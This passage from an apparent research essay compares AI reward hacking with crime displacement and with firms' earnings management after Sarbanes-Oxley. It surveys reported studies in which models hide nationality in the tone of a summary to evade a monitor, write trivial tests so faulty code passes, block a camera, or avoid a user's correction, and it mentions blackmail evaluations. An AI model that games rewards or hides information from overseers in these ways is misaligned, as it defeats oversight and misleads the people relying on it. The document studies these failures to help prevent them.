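Christiano and colleagues explore a related idea in which people question the system about many similar situations and penalize inconsistent answers. A deceptive system would have to stay consistent across questions it could not foresee, so honest answers might take less computation than false ones. However, the system only has to pass checks that people can apply. The difficulty of passing them may depend mostly on how people understand the world, while honest answers get harder to give as the system's own understanding becomes more complex. For a complicated enough system, looking consistent could be easier than explaining what it knows. Christiano and colleagues call this objection "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might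 still favor honesty.

### Where researchers have counted displacement

Much of the best evidence on displacement comes from research on crime. If a city adds locks, gates or patrols in one place, offenders may move to another street, offend at another time, choose other victims, change their methods or switch to a different crime. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier in particular settings instead of trying to reform offenders.

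Guerette and Bowers found that crime was displaced in 26% of 574 observations. In 27%, they found the opposite, with benefits spreading to places, times or targets that the project had not covered. They could compare these side effects with the project's main effect in only 13 studies. In those studies, when crime moved to other places, it tended to increase there by less than the project had reduced it.

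Displacement and a large overall gain can occur together. When gates closed off the backs of one group of houses, burglars entered more often from the front, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

The benefits of a crackdown can spread because offenders don't know exactly where it ends, or because an unfamiliar target takes more effort. The same could happen with other monitoring. For example, an executive who hears that auditors are checking estimates more carefully may also hesitate to offer unusual year-end discounts. In the two-route model, a stricter check on reports would then raise both a and c, so distortion could fall even without a separate check on it.

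Later research on policing gives similar results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed projects that concentrated police on the small places where crime clusters. It found noteworthy reductions in crime and disorder in 62 of 78 tests. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomized experiments, but nearby areas tended to benefit too. Braga and Weisburd (2020) quote a National Research Council committee's finding that these strategies reduce crime "without simply displacing" it.

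*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Bogotá that challenges that consensus. The researchers worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. They estimated that crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but crime, especially property crime, appeared to move nearby. Their results ruled out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. This is strong evidence that displacement is not always small, because the experiment was randomized and large enough to track effects across a network of streets.

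The reassuring counts also leave out displacement that nobody looked for. In the 2009 review, only 5% of the observations were tests for a shift to other times, but 36% of those tests found one. Another 14% were tests for a shift to other targets, and 33% of those found one, compared with 23% of the tests for a shift to other places. These higher rates do not prove that shifts to other times or targets are more common, because researchers may have tested for them mainly where they expected them. But the overall rate of 26% is a poor guide to kinds of displacement that researchers rarely examined.

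The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises treating the counts as a general guide. Many of the studies had designs too weak to establish displacement or rule it out, and most could not compare the amount of displacement with the gains. These limits matter for reward hacking because switching from false reports to real distortions is more like taking up a different crime than moving to another street, and an evaluator who counted only false reports would record the switch as a complete success.

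Displacement may also depend on motive. In the working-paper version of the Bogotá study, Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move, while a police presence may permanently prevent some crimes of passion. If they are right, property crime is the better comparison for reward hacking, because a manager with a quarterly target and an AI system rewarded in training for each successful task both face steady pressure. A displacement rate averaged over many kinds of crime may therefore be too low for either case.

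## The view that the reward matters more than the monitor

In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve the teacher's own performance rating. Better exam security might have prevented this, but it would not stop a teacher from raising scores by teaching only what the test covers. According to the third view, both problems have the same cause, a strong reward for a narrow score. As long as harmful real actions can raise the score, policing reports leaves that cause in place, so the designer has to change either the reward or the agent's goals.

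### When weak incentives work best

The Greenville case comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which presents the economic theory that Wang and Huang later applied to AI. As in the AI version, rewarding the tasks that are easy to measure draws the worker's attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if the employer can measure some tasks well and the worker responds strongly to bonuses.

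Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary willingly works eight hours a day and doesn't mind how the hours are divided. The school asks for four hours on tested skills and four on writing and curiosity. If the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it, the total value is 4. The school then adds a bonus for test scores. The teacher now works 12 hours, all on tested skills, because only those hours earn extra money. The total value falls to about 3.5, even though the teacher works 50% more hours.

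This result depends on the teacher being willing to work without a bonus. If a fixed salary produced no work, a value of 3.5 would be much better than nothing. An AI agent that starts training with no useful behavior is in that position, so its designer can't simply remove the reward. The argument for weak rewards is stronger for a language model that already does much of what its designer wants.

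Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe displacement. Factory workers who earn a fixed amount per item may produce more items of lower quality. If the employer starts monitoring quality, the workers may instead misuse or neglect the machines they share. Paying less per item would weaken the motive both to lower quality and to mistreat the machines.

George Baker's 1992 model, which Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, explains weak incentives without relying on workers' dislike of risky pay, as earlier theories mostly had. In the model, the agent learns more about its circumstances after signing the contract, and an imperfect performance measure leads it to work hard in the wrong circumstances. The employer therefore does best with a weaker incentive than the standard theory recommends.

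The same reasoning applies to an agent that can distort the world. Suppose tampering is already impossible, and the agent earns a fixed reward for each point. As in the earlier examples, e points of honest work cost the agent e²/2, and d points of distortion cost it 4d²/2. Each honest point is worth 10 to the designer, who must also compensate the agent for its costs. The last three columns show the designer's net gain for three levels of damage per point of distortion.

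| Reward per point | Honest points | Distorted points | No damage | Damage of 20 | Damage of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 0 | −40 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 37.5 | −12.5 | −62.5 |

The best reward is 8 per point if distortion does no damage, 4 if it does 20 in damage per point, and 0 if it does 40. Stricter checks on reports would not change any of these figures.

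Weakening the incentive is harder with an AI system than with a paid employee. Halving every reward makes no difference to an agent that maximizes total reward, since the same behavior still scores highest. A designer can instead train the agent for less time or penalize it for moving far from its original behavior.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. An employer can put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another. A designer might similarly reward one coding agent for speed and leave security to a second agent whose reward doesn't depend on speed. The employer can also reduce the need for bonuses by restricting what workers do, for example by barring salespeople from selling competitors' products. But somebody has to enforce those restrictions, so this remedy still needs a monitor.

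### Removing the reason to tamper

Some AI researchers want to keep strong rewards but redesign the agent so that it gains nothing by tampering. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to look for such designs. The designer draws a diagram with arrows from each cause to its effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through, say, a sensor to the agent's reward, the agent gains nothing by controlling the sensor.

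Everitt and Hutter apply this method to the grid of rocks and diamonds. In one version, the initial reward function mistakenly favors rocks, but a user corrects it if the agent walks past. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, like the earlier comparison agent, will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks if it foresees how a correction would change its later behavior. It prevents the correction without rewriting the function itself.

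Everitt and Hutter therefore consider an agent that plans as if its current reward function will govern all its future actions. This agent has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, and in the example it gathers diamonds. Another agent treats what the user says as evidence about a goal that the agent cannot alter. It goes to the user first, learns that the goal is diamonds, and gathers them.

The designer can deal with faked inputs by rewarding the agent according to its beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera still has the information that no diamond is there. This approach works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

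Each design has drawbacks. The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can't prepare for them. The agent that learns from the user depends on the designer's assumptions about how feedback relates to the goal, and may dismiss a valid correction if those assumptions are wrong. It might also interrogate the user forcefully to learn more. Everitt and Hutter derive these results for ideal agents in small examples, so the results don't show how much performance a large trained system would lose.

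The designs block tampering but don't stop a system from distorting the world. For example, the elevator that never lets its passengers out has an intact reward function, accurate sensors and true beliefs.

### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a related idea on trained agents. A supervisor rates how desirable an action is, considering its long-term consequences, and the agent learns to choose the highest-rated action. Normally the agent receives a rating for the action it has just taken, so if that action corrupts the rating, training reinforces the corruption.

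Decoupled approval breaks this link. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

For example, an agent chooses between working, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. It currently chooses each half the time. With ordinary ratings, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent is tampering half the time whichever action it asks about, so both ratings rise by 5 on average. Working then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to work.

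The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. If tampering raises only its own ratings, then in this example tampering averages a rating of 5 and working averages 1, so the method fails. The method would succeed if the agent tampered only 5% of the time, because the average rating for tampering would then be 0.5. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can still work despite such actions as long as the agent rarely tries them.

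In their experiment, agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent saw ever differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount. The return in the table is the true reward from apples.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
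|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it, which presumably moved the blocks by accident. It also reduced the return by about 7%. Switching to approval, even without decoupling, produced most of the improvement. Agents in the third row went after the apples and tampered only when they came across a block on the way. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

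The real loss is probably higher than 7%. The ratings came from a network that the researchers had already trained on the true reward, so the simulated supervisor knew the task very well. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

Decoupled approval does not by itself prevent world distortion. A supervisor who foresees the damage will rate a harmful action low, but training will reinforce any harmful action the supervisor likes.

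### Judging plans instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go further by refusing to reward later results. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what each action earns:

*ordinary training: reward now + expected future rewards*

*MONA: reward now + an overseer's estimate of the action's future usefulness*

The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. A factory manager under such a scheme would earn credit for a production plan when proposing it, and nothing extra if profit later rose. An owner who expected to sell 10,000 units could reject a plan to make 20,000.

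MONA is meant to stop reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. It can therefore block both tampering and world distortion, as long as the overseer doesn't approve of the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same feedback for both methods.

In the first experiment, a Google language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. Over ten training runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, so that even bad code would pass. This is close to tampering because the model weakened the measurement of its own work, although it had permission to write the tests.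 Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by held-out tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to normal use.

The second setting is the closest to world distortion. The model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its loan decisions were more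 accurate, but it made them in a way the designer had ruled out. With MONA, the model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty for mentioning nationality, so the model earned reward for doing so. The model still hid the information in the tone. The researchers think it was already inclined not to mention nationality before training began. This suggests that the reward for accurate decisions was enough to produce the hidden signal without the penalty, which supports the view that the reward matters more than the monitor.

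The third setting was a small grid in which the agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. When the overseer's estimates were less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate estimates, though, the researchers could find a planning distance that gave good performance without hacking.

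MONA stops working if results influence the approval. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each decision, and the approval depended on how that decision turned out. The model being trained soon learned to use tone to steer the copy, and nationality again affected the loans. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing whether it works.

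The method also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. And because the agent earns reward from approval, it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action they are evaluating.

### Changing what the agent wants

If an agent cared about the designer's purpose, it would have no reason to tamper or to distort the world. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to change the motives of Claude, Anthropic's language model. They tested the model in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

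They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, but bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this training, to about 1%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised people facing their own dilemmas did equally well with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also improved behavior on a broader audit more than training on examples of the AI resisting temptation did.

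In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's intended values and stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks were designed to make the model harmless. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards on tasks that reward cheating, and they still recommend aggressive monitoring during training.

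Lindsey (2026) is more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warning that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence that alignment training can generalize. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery, and the best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Training for motives might reduce both kinds of gaming, but these studies don't show that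 it would still work when the reward favors either one.

### The case for keeping outcome rewards

People who favor monitoring can reply that developers reward outcomes because it works. Developers can reward a correct solution without knowing how to find one, and an agent may find a solution that no overseer would have approved in advance. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later understood how good it was. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have struggled to find that move.

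Whether it is worth giving up such moves depends on what else the agent might discover. Suppose a strategy that the overseer can't understand has a value of 20 if it is good and -100 if it is harmful. Ruling out all such strategies is better only if more than one in six is harmful. It would be a mistake in Go, where winning is exactly what the designer wants, but it might not be for an agent running a business.

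AI systems can also game approval. Language models trained on human ratings learn to give the answers people want to hear, and the robot hand fooled a human judge by only seeming to grasp an object. An overseer whose approval determines the reward is a monitor, so decoupled approval and MONA still depend on monitoring, although the monitor judges actions and plans instead of results.

Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised developers in January 2025 to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA, because systems were then weak enough for people to catch most hacks. They expected this to change as systems improved. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor by reading what it writes. Lindsey's team is responding by monitoring the activity inside the model.

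Whether it is better to monitor plans or results may depend on the task. A factory owner can see that making twice as many goods as the factory can sell is a bad plan, but the profit it produces could easily mislead them. The experts misjudged AlphaGo's move, and the result of the game was a better guide.

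## Did firms switch from false accounts to real distortions?

After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other American companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act made it riskier to bias a company's accounts. But managers could still set prices, production and research budgets as they liked, and investors still expected them to hit their earnings targets. If people respond to stricter reporting rules by distorting the activity being reported, managers should have shifted from biasing their accounts to distorting these business decisions after the Act passed.

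### What the Act changed

Chief executives and chief financial officers now had to certify their company's accounts, and companies had to disclose weaknesses in the internal controls meant to catch errors and fraud. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If a company had to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the SEC could make its top executives repay their bonuses, although it has rarely used this power.

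Wilson (2006), in *The Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Earnings Management Behavior*, expected the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to make accrual manipulation riskier because executives faced more legal liability, auditors became more independent and the public knew more about aggressive accounting. In the two-route model, the Act raised a, which sets how quickly the penalty for tampering grows, but had little effect on c, the equivalent for distortion.

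### What executives said they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a new project even if the delay slightly reduced the firm's value.

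Graham and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical project that returns 16% when the firm's capital costs 12%. The project is worth doing, but starting it now would take 10 cents off this quarter's earnings per share, which analysts expect to be $1.90.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with the project | Average chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
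| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The chance falls by 21 points when the project would make the firm miss the forecast, so the target clearly matters. The last row, where the firm is 50 cents short, is more surprising. Only 12% of executives said they would be more willing to accept the project at 50 cents short than at 10 cents short, although Graham and colleagues expected more of them to accept it. A firm that is 50 cents short will miss the forecast whatever it does, and in the two-route model an agent stops gaming when it can't close the gap.

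These executives seem to value each extra cent as well as reaching the target. If so, stricter checks on the accounts would lead fewer of them to give up real distortion, but also fewer to take it up, than if only the target mattered, because false accounting and real distortion are only loosely linked when every gain is rewarded.

The survey can't show a switch, because it recorded what executives said they were willing to do and had no earlier round from before the Act for comparison. It took place in late 2003, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, an announcement by Duke University's business school. Graham and colleagues accept that the Act may have changed how managers manipulate earnings. They also suggest that managers may find it easier to admit to manipulating earnings through business decisions than through accounting. In a 1990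 survey, managers had already rated manipulation through business decisions as more ethical.

The interviews help explain why managers might consider real actions safer. One finance chief said that auditors can question a firm's accounting policies but can't readily challenge what it does in the ordinary course of business. Another preferred real actions but found them harder because they require detailed knowledge of the firm's operations. This executive called relying on accounting instead "laziness".

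### Looking for manipulation in published accounts

The best-known evidence of a switch comes from *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007; published in a journal in 2008). The study covers 8,157 non-financial firms from 1987 to 2005, for a total of 87,217 firm-years (one firm in one year).

Cohen and colleagues estimated what was normal for each firm and treated any departure from it as a sign of manipulation. For each industry and year, they fitted an equation that predicts a firm's accruals from its change in revenue and its property and equipment. A firm's abnormal accruals are its actual accruals minus the predicted ones. They mostly used the size of this difference, not its direction, because accruals biased upward in one year tend to be corrected downward later.

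For real earnings management, they used three measures from Roychowdhury's earlier work.

| Measure | What predicts the normal level | Sign of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | Sales and the change in sales | Low, because of discounts or easy credit |
| Production costs | Sales and the last two changes in sales | High, because of overproduction or discounts |
| Discretionary spending | The previous year's sales | Low, because of cuts |

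For example, suppose firms in an industry typically spend 30 cents on discretionary items for each dollar of the previous year's sales. A firm that sold $100 million last year and spends $25 million this year is $5 million below normal.

Discretionary spending combines research, advertising, and selling, general and administrative expenses, so a cut could mean that a firm cancelled a drug trial or that it moved to a cheaper head office. If a firm reported its overheads but gave no figure for research or advertising, Cohen and colleagues counted the missing item as zero.

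The measures also rely on the assumption that firms in the same industry would look alike if none of them manipulated anything. Anup Srivastava criticized this assumption in 2019 because competitors often follow different strategies. For instance, a retailer that always sells cheaply may look as though it is discounting to hit a target. In Cohen and colleagues' data, abnormal discretionary spending varies between firms with a standard deviation of 58% of a firm's assets, far more than any plausible amount of manipulation.

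Abnormal accruals have a similar problem. Cohen and colleagues examined 12 firms with very high values and found that more than half had large write-downs or restructuring charges. Most of the others had been through mergers or had fast-growing inventory and unpaid customer bills. But the measure picks up some misconduct, since all but one of the firms in the accounting scandals were in the top tenth for abnormal accruals in 2000 and 2001.

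### Before and after 2002

Abnormal accruals rose steadily through the 1990s, jumped during the scandals and then fell. The fitted trend reaches about 12% of assets in 2001 and drops to about 8% in 2002, roughly its 1997 level, so some of the drop may be a return to normal after two unusual years. An earlier draft of the study, *Trends in Earnings Management and Informativeness of Earnings Announcements*, found that the increase before the Act was mainly in poorly performing industries.

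The next table shows how far each measure departed from its long-run trend, mostly as a share of the firm's assets. Every published figure is statistically significant except the first one for production costs.

| Measure | Sign of manipulation | 2000–2001 | 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal accruals (size) | Up | +0.027 | −0.015 |
| Production costs | Up | +0.008 | +0.032 |
| Operating cash flow | Down | −0.007 | +0.007 |
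| Discretionary spending | Down | +0.008 | −0.011 |
| Combined real measure, as published | Unclear | +0.033 | +0.041 |
| Combined real measure, signs corrected | Up | +0.007 | +0.036 |

For a firm with $100 million in assets, this means that after the Act abnormal accruals were $1.5 million below trend, production costs were $3.2 million above it and discretionary spending was $1.1 million below it. These changes are consistent with firms switching from false accounts to real distortions. The rise in production costs was larger among manufacturers, the only firms that can overproduce. Cash flow rose, although discounts and overproduction would lower it. But cutting a research budget raises cash flow, so the rise doesn't rule out manipulation.

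The paper's combined measure has a more serious problem. Cohen and colleagues standardized the three real measures and added them without reversing the signs of cash flow and discretionary spending. Suppose a firm overproduces by one unit, loses one unit of cash flow and cuts spending by one unit. All three changes indicate manipulation, but they add up to −1. With the two signs reversed, they add up to 3.

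Correcting the error strengthens the evidence for a switch. On the published measure, real manipulation was already well above trend in 2000 and 2001, when accrual manipulation peaked. After controls for economic growth, firm size, auditors and executive pay, the published figures are almost identical, at 0.031 for the scandal years and 0.032 for the years after the Act. That looks more like two kinds of gaming rising together than like one replacing the other. The last row of the table, which Cohen and colleagues did not calculate, corrects the error by adding production costs and subtracting the other two measures. It shows a small rise during the scandals and a much larger one after the Act.

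Cohen and colleagues also looked at firms that only just met a target, since these are more likely to have manipulated their earnings. They counted a firm as just avoiding a loss if its profit was between zero and 0.5% of its assets, and as just matching the previous year if its profit rose by an amount in the same range. They counted it as just meeting analysts' forecasts if it beat them by no more than a cent per share.

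| Target the firm just met | Abnormal accruals, before and after the Act | Published real measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a loss | 0.073, 0.052 | −0.114, 0.010 |
| Last year's profit | 0.048, 0.029 | −0.103, 0.004 |
| Analysts' forecast | 0.032, 0.024 | −0.087, −0.034 |

In every group, accruals fell and the real measure rose. (The paper gives the first change in the real measure as 0.214, but the two figures differ by only 0.124.) But these results use the faulty combined measure, and Cohen and colleagues did not report whether the real measure rose more in these firms than in others. They do mention that the suspect firms scored lower on real manipulation than other firms, both before and after the Act. This is odd for firms chosen as likely manipulators, although spending cuts would lower their scores when the signs are wrong.

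The study also cannot separate the Act's effects from those of other changes around 2002. The Act reached all the firms at about the same time, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Investors, auditors and regulators became more vigilant after the scandals, and managers may have become more careful because of the bad publicity. Cohen and colleagues write that they are "cautious in making any causality inferences".

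### Real actions first, accounting afterwards

A manager can cut research or overproduce only while the year is under way, but can adjust accounting estimates after it ends. *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management* (Zang, 2012) used this sequence to test whether managers substitute one method for the other. According to a summary from HKUST, Zang's university in Hong Kong, the study covered 6,680 firm-years from 1987 to 2008 in which a firm had just met or beaten a target.

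Managers used less accrual manipulation when real manipulation had raised earnings by more than expected, and more when it had raised them by less. For example, a manager who needs another 10 cents per share might expect 6 cents from a year-end sale and plan to get the other 4 by lowering the estimate of bad debts. If the sale brings in only 4 cents, the manager can lower the estimate further to get 6. Displacement requires this kind of link, in which managers use both methods to reach the same target.

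The order of events also suggests a drawback of strict accounting rules. If managers can no longer adjust the estimates in January, they have to close the whole gap by December, before they know its exact size. A cautious manager might then cut more research than turns out to be necessary.

Zang found that the mix depended on the relative drawbacks of the two methods. Firms used more real manipulation if regulators scrutinized their accounts more closely, if earlier accrual manipulation had left little room for more, or if they had short operating cycles, which leave less scope for biasing estimates. They relied more on accrual manipulation if they were weak competitors or in poor financial health, if institutional investors monitored them closely, or if they faced high tax rates. A struggling firm, for instance, can less easily afford the cash that real manipulation sacrifices.

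Zang measured regulatory scrutiny by whether a year came before or after the Act, so the result on scrutiny is as hard to interpret as Cohen and colleagues' results. Operating cycles and earlier manipulation differ between firms at any one time, so the findings about them don't depend on what changed in 2002 and are more convincing.

### Checks that reached some firms and not others

A fairer test compares firms that face a new check with similar firms that do not. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) studies clawbacks, which are company rules that let the board take back executives' pay if it was based on misstated accounts. Among the non-financial firms in a broad index of American shares, the number with clawbacks rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009. The study pairs 236 adopters with firms that had no clawback but were similar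 in size, growth, profitability, governance and other respects, then compares how each group changed.

Among firms with positive abnormal accruals, those accruals fell by 2% of assets relative to the comparison firms. Discretionary spending fell by 2.4% and operating cash flow by 1.4%, while production costs did not change. About 58% of adopters shifted from accrual manipulation to real manipulation, compared with 30% of the other firms. Chan and colleagues correctly reversed the signs when they combined their measures.

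They also report that total earnings management did not fall and may have risen slightly. This result is less informative than it sounds because the total includes each firm's accruals with their original sign, so negative accruals offset positive ones. Clawbacks had almost no effect on accruals measured this way (−0.2% of assets), so the tampering component of the total could not offset a rise in distortion.

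The shift occurred mainly in firms whose managers were under the most pressure to hit short-term targets. The measure of real manipulation rose by 0.039 in firms with strong growth prospects but by only 0.013 in the rest, which was not statistically significant. There was a similar difference between firms with many short-term institutional investors and firms with few. This fits the displacement view, in which agents with more at stake keep gaming by another method. However, accrual manipulation did not clearly fall in the firms under less pressure, so these firms provide no evidence that tighter monitoring made managers give up gaming.

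The main weakness is that boards chose to adopt clawbacks. A board that has just decided to be stricter about pay may also be stricter about budgets, so lower spending may reflect good management. Matching firms on their recorded characteristics can't rule this out.

The SEC's reviews provide another test, because the regulator decides which firms to question. When its staff see a possible problem in a company's filings, they send a comment letter asking the company to explain, normally within 10 business days. The SEC later publishes the exchange. Its reviewers focus on accounting and disclosure and do not judge whether a transaction made business sense.

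*The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) examined firms from 2004 to 2013, after the Act had taken effect. In the two years after a letter, firms had lower abnormal accruals and higher real manipulation. Compared with firms of similar size that received no letter, their accruals fell by 2.2% of assets and their real measure rose by 0.156. Both results were weak, since differences at least this large would arise by chance about 8% or 9% of the time if letters had no effect. The firms that received letters also had much higher real manipulation to begin with, so matching on size alone left a large difference between the groups.

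The final version, which Cunningham and colleagues published in 2020, used a closer match and compared different kinds of SEC letters. Firms switched to real manipulation after letters that questioned their estimates and accruals, but not after letters that only questioned how they had classified items. That difference is hard to explain by the SEC writing to troubled firms, unless firms with questionable estimates were about to cut spending for some other reason. The switch was also weaker in firms with high institutional ownership, which suggests that large investors can watch for real manipulation when regulators do not.

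Cunningham and colleagues found no significant change in total earnings management. Even with correct signs, a constant total does not mean that each dollar of tampering became a dollar of distortion, because the total adds abnormal accruals to all three real measures, and those measures do not match changes in profit dollar for dollar. The overproducing factory, for example, would score $300,000 for extra production costs and another $300,000 for lost cash flow, although its profit rose by $500,000. If a firm instead cuts $1 million from research, its spending falls by $1 million and its cash flow rises by the same amount, so the two measures cancel out and the total shows no manipulation.

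### Firms that use both methods

Some researchers have found that firms combine the two methods. In *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, Li (2017) found that chief executives with more share-based pay used more of both, and concluded that the methods are complements. In *The Real and Accruals-based Earnings Management Behaviours*, Kuo, Ning and Song found that the two rose and fell together in Chinese listed firms from 2002 to 2011. They attribute this to weak investor protection.

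Cohen and colleagues report that abnormal accruals are negatively correlated with all three real measures and treat this as evidence of substitution, but only one of the three correlations fits that interpretation. Firms with high accruals tended to have low cash flow (a correlation of −0.24) and low discretionary spending (−0.16), and both are signs of more real manipulation, not less. The correlation with production costs does point to a trade-off, but at −0.03 it is tiny. The correlation with cash flow is also partly automatic, because accruals are by definition earnings minus cash flow.

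None of these correlations shows whether monitoring causes displacement. In the two-route model, doubling the gap an agent must close doubles both its tampering and its distortion, so the two methods will look like complements across firms under different amounts of pressure, even though a stricter monitor would shift each firm from tampering to distortion. Researchers therefore need to track firms as their monitoring changes, as the studies of clawbacks and comment letters do.

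### Later studies of the same period

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, tried to replicate Cohen and colleagues' study, with mixed success. They also varied its sample, equations and definitions, and added years after 2005. Many of the original conclusions held up, but the decline in accrual manipulation and the rise in real manipulation depended on some of the researchers' choices. The trade-off between the two methods was also weaker after the Act, though it should have been at least as strong if the Act had pushed firms from one method to the other.

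Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose (2021) challenge the displacement claim more directly in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, which covers 1996 to 2018. After controlling for other influences, they found that both kinds of manipulation fell soon after the new rules. Real manipulation stayed lower, but accrual manipulation eventually returned to its old level. These results suggest that the Act, which targeted accrual manipulation, curbed it for a while without pushing firms into real manipulation.

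The two studies may disagree partly because they start in different years. Cohen and colleagues compare the period after the Act with 15 earlier years, whereas Espahbodi and colleagues use only six, which fall almost entirely in the boom and the scandals. If manipulation was unusually high in those six years, later years will look better by comparison. Neither baseline is clearly the right one, so a general trend in American accounts is too sensitive to the choice of years to support the argument for displacement on its own.

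Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. Pham and Duong's *Substitution between Accrual and Real Earnings Management* (2025) studied companies newly listed on a Vietnamese stock exchange between 2009 and 2019. Better auditing seemed to limit accrual manipulation but not real manipulation, as one would expect when a monitor checks only the accounts. But after considering auditing and local institutions, the study found limited evidence that firms replaced one method with the other. As in Zang's study, managers adjusted accruals after the year ended in response to how real manipulation had turned out. Newly listed firms face unusual pressures, so these results may not apply to established companies. They do suggest that managers can use both methods to hit one target without fully replacing the manipulation an auditor prevents.

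### How much depended on pay

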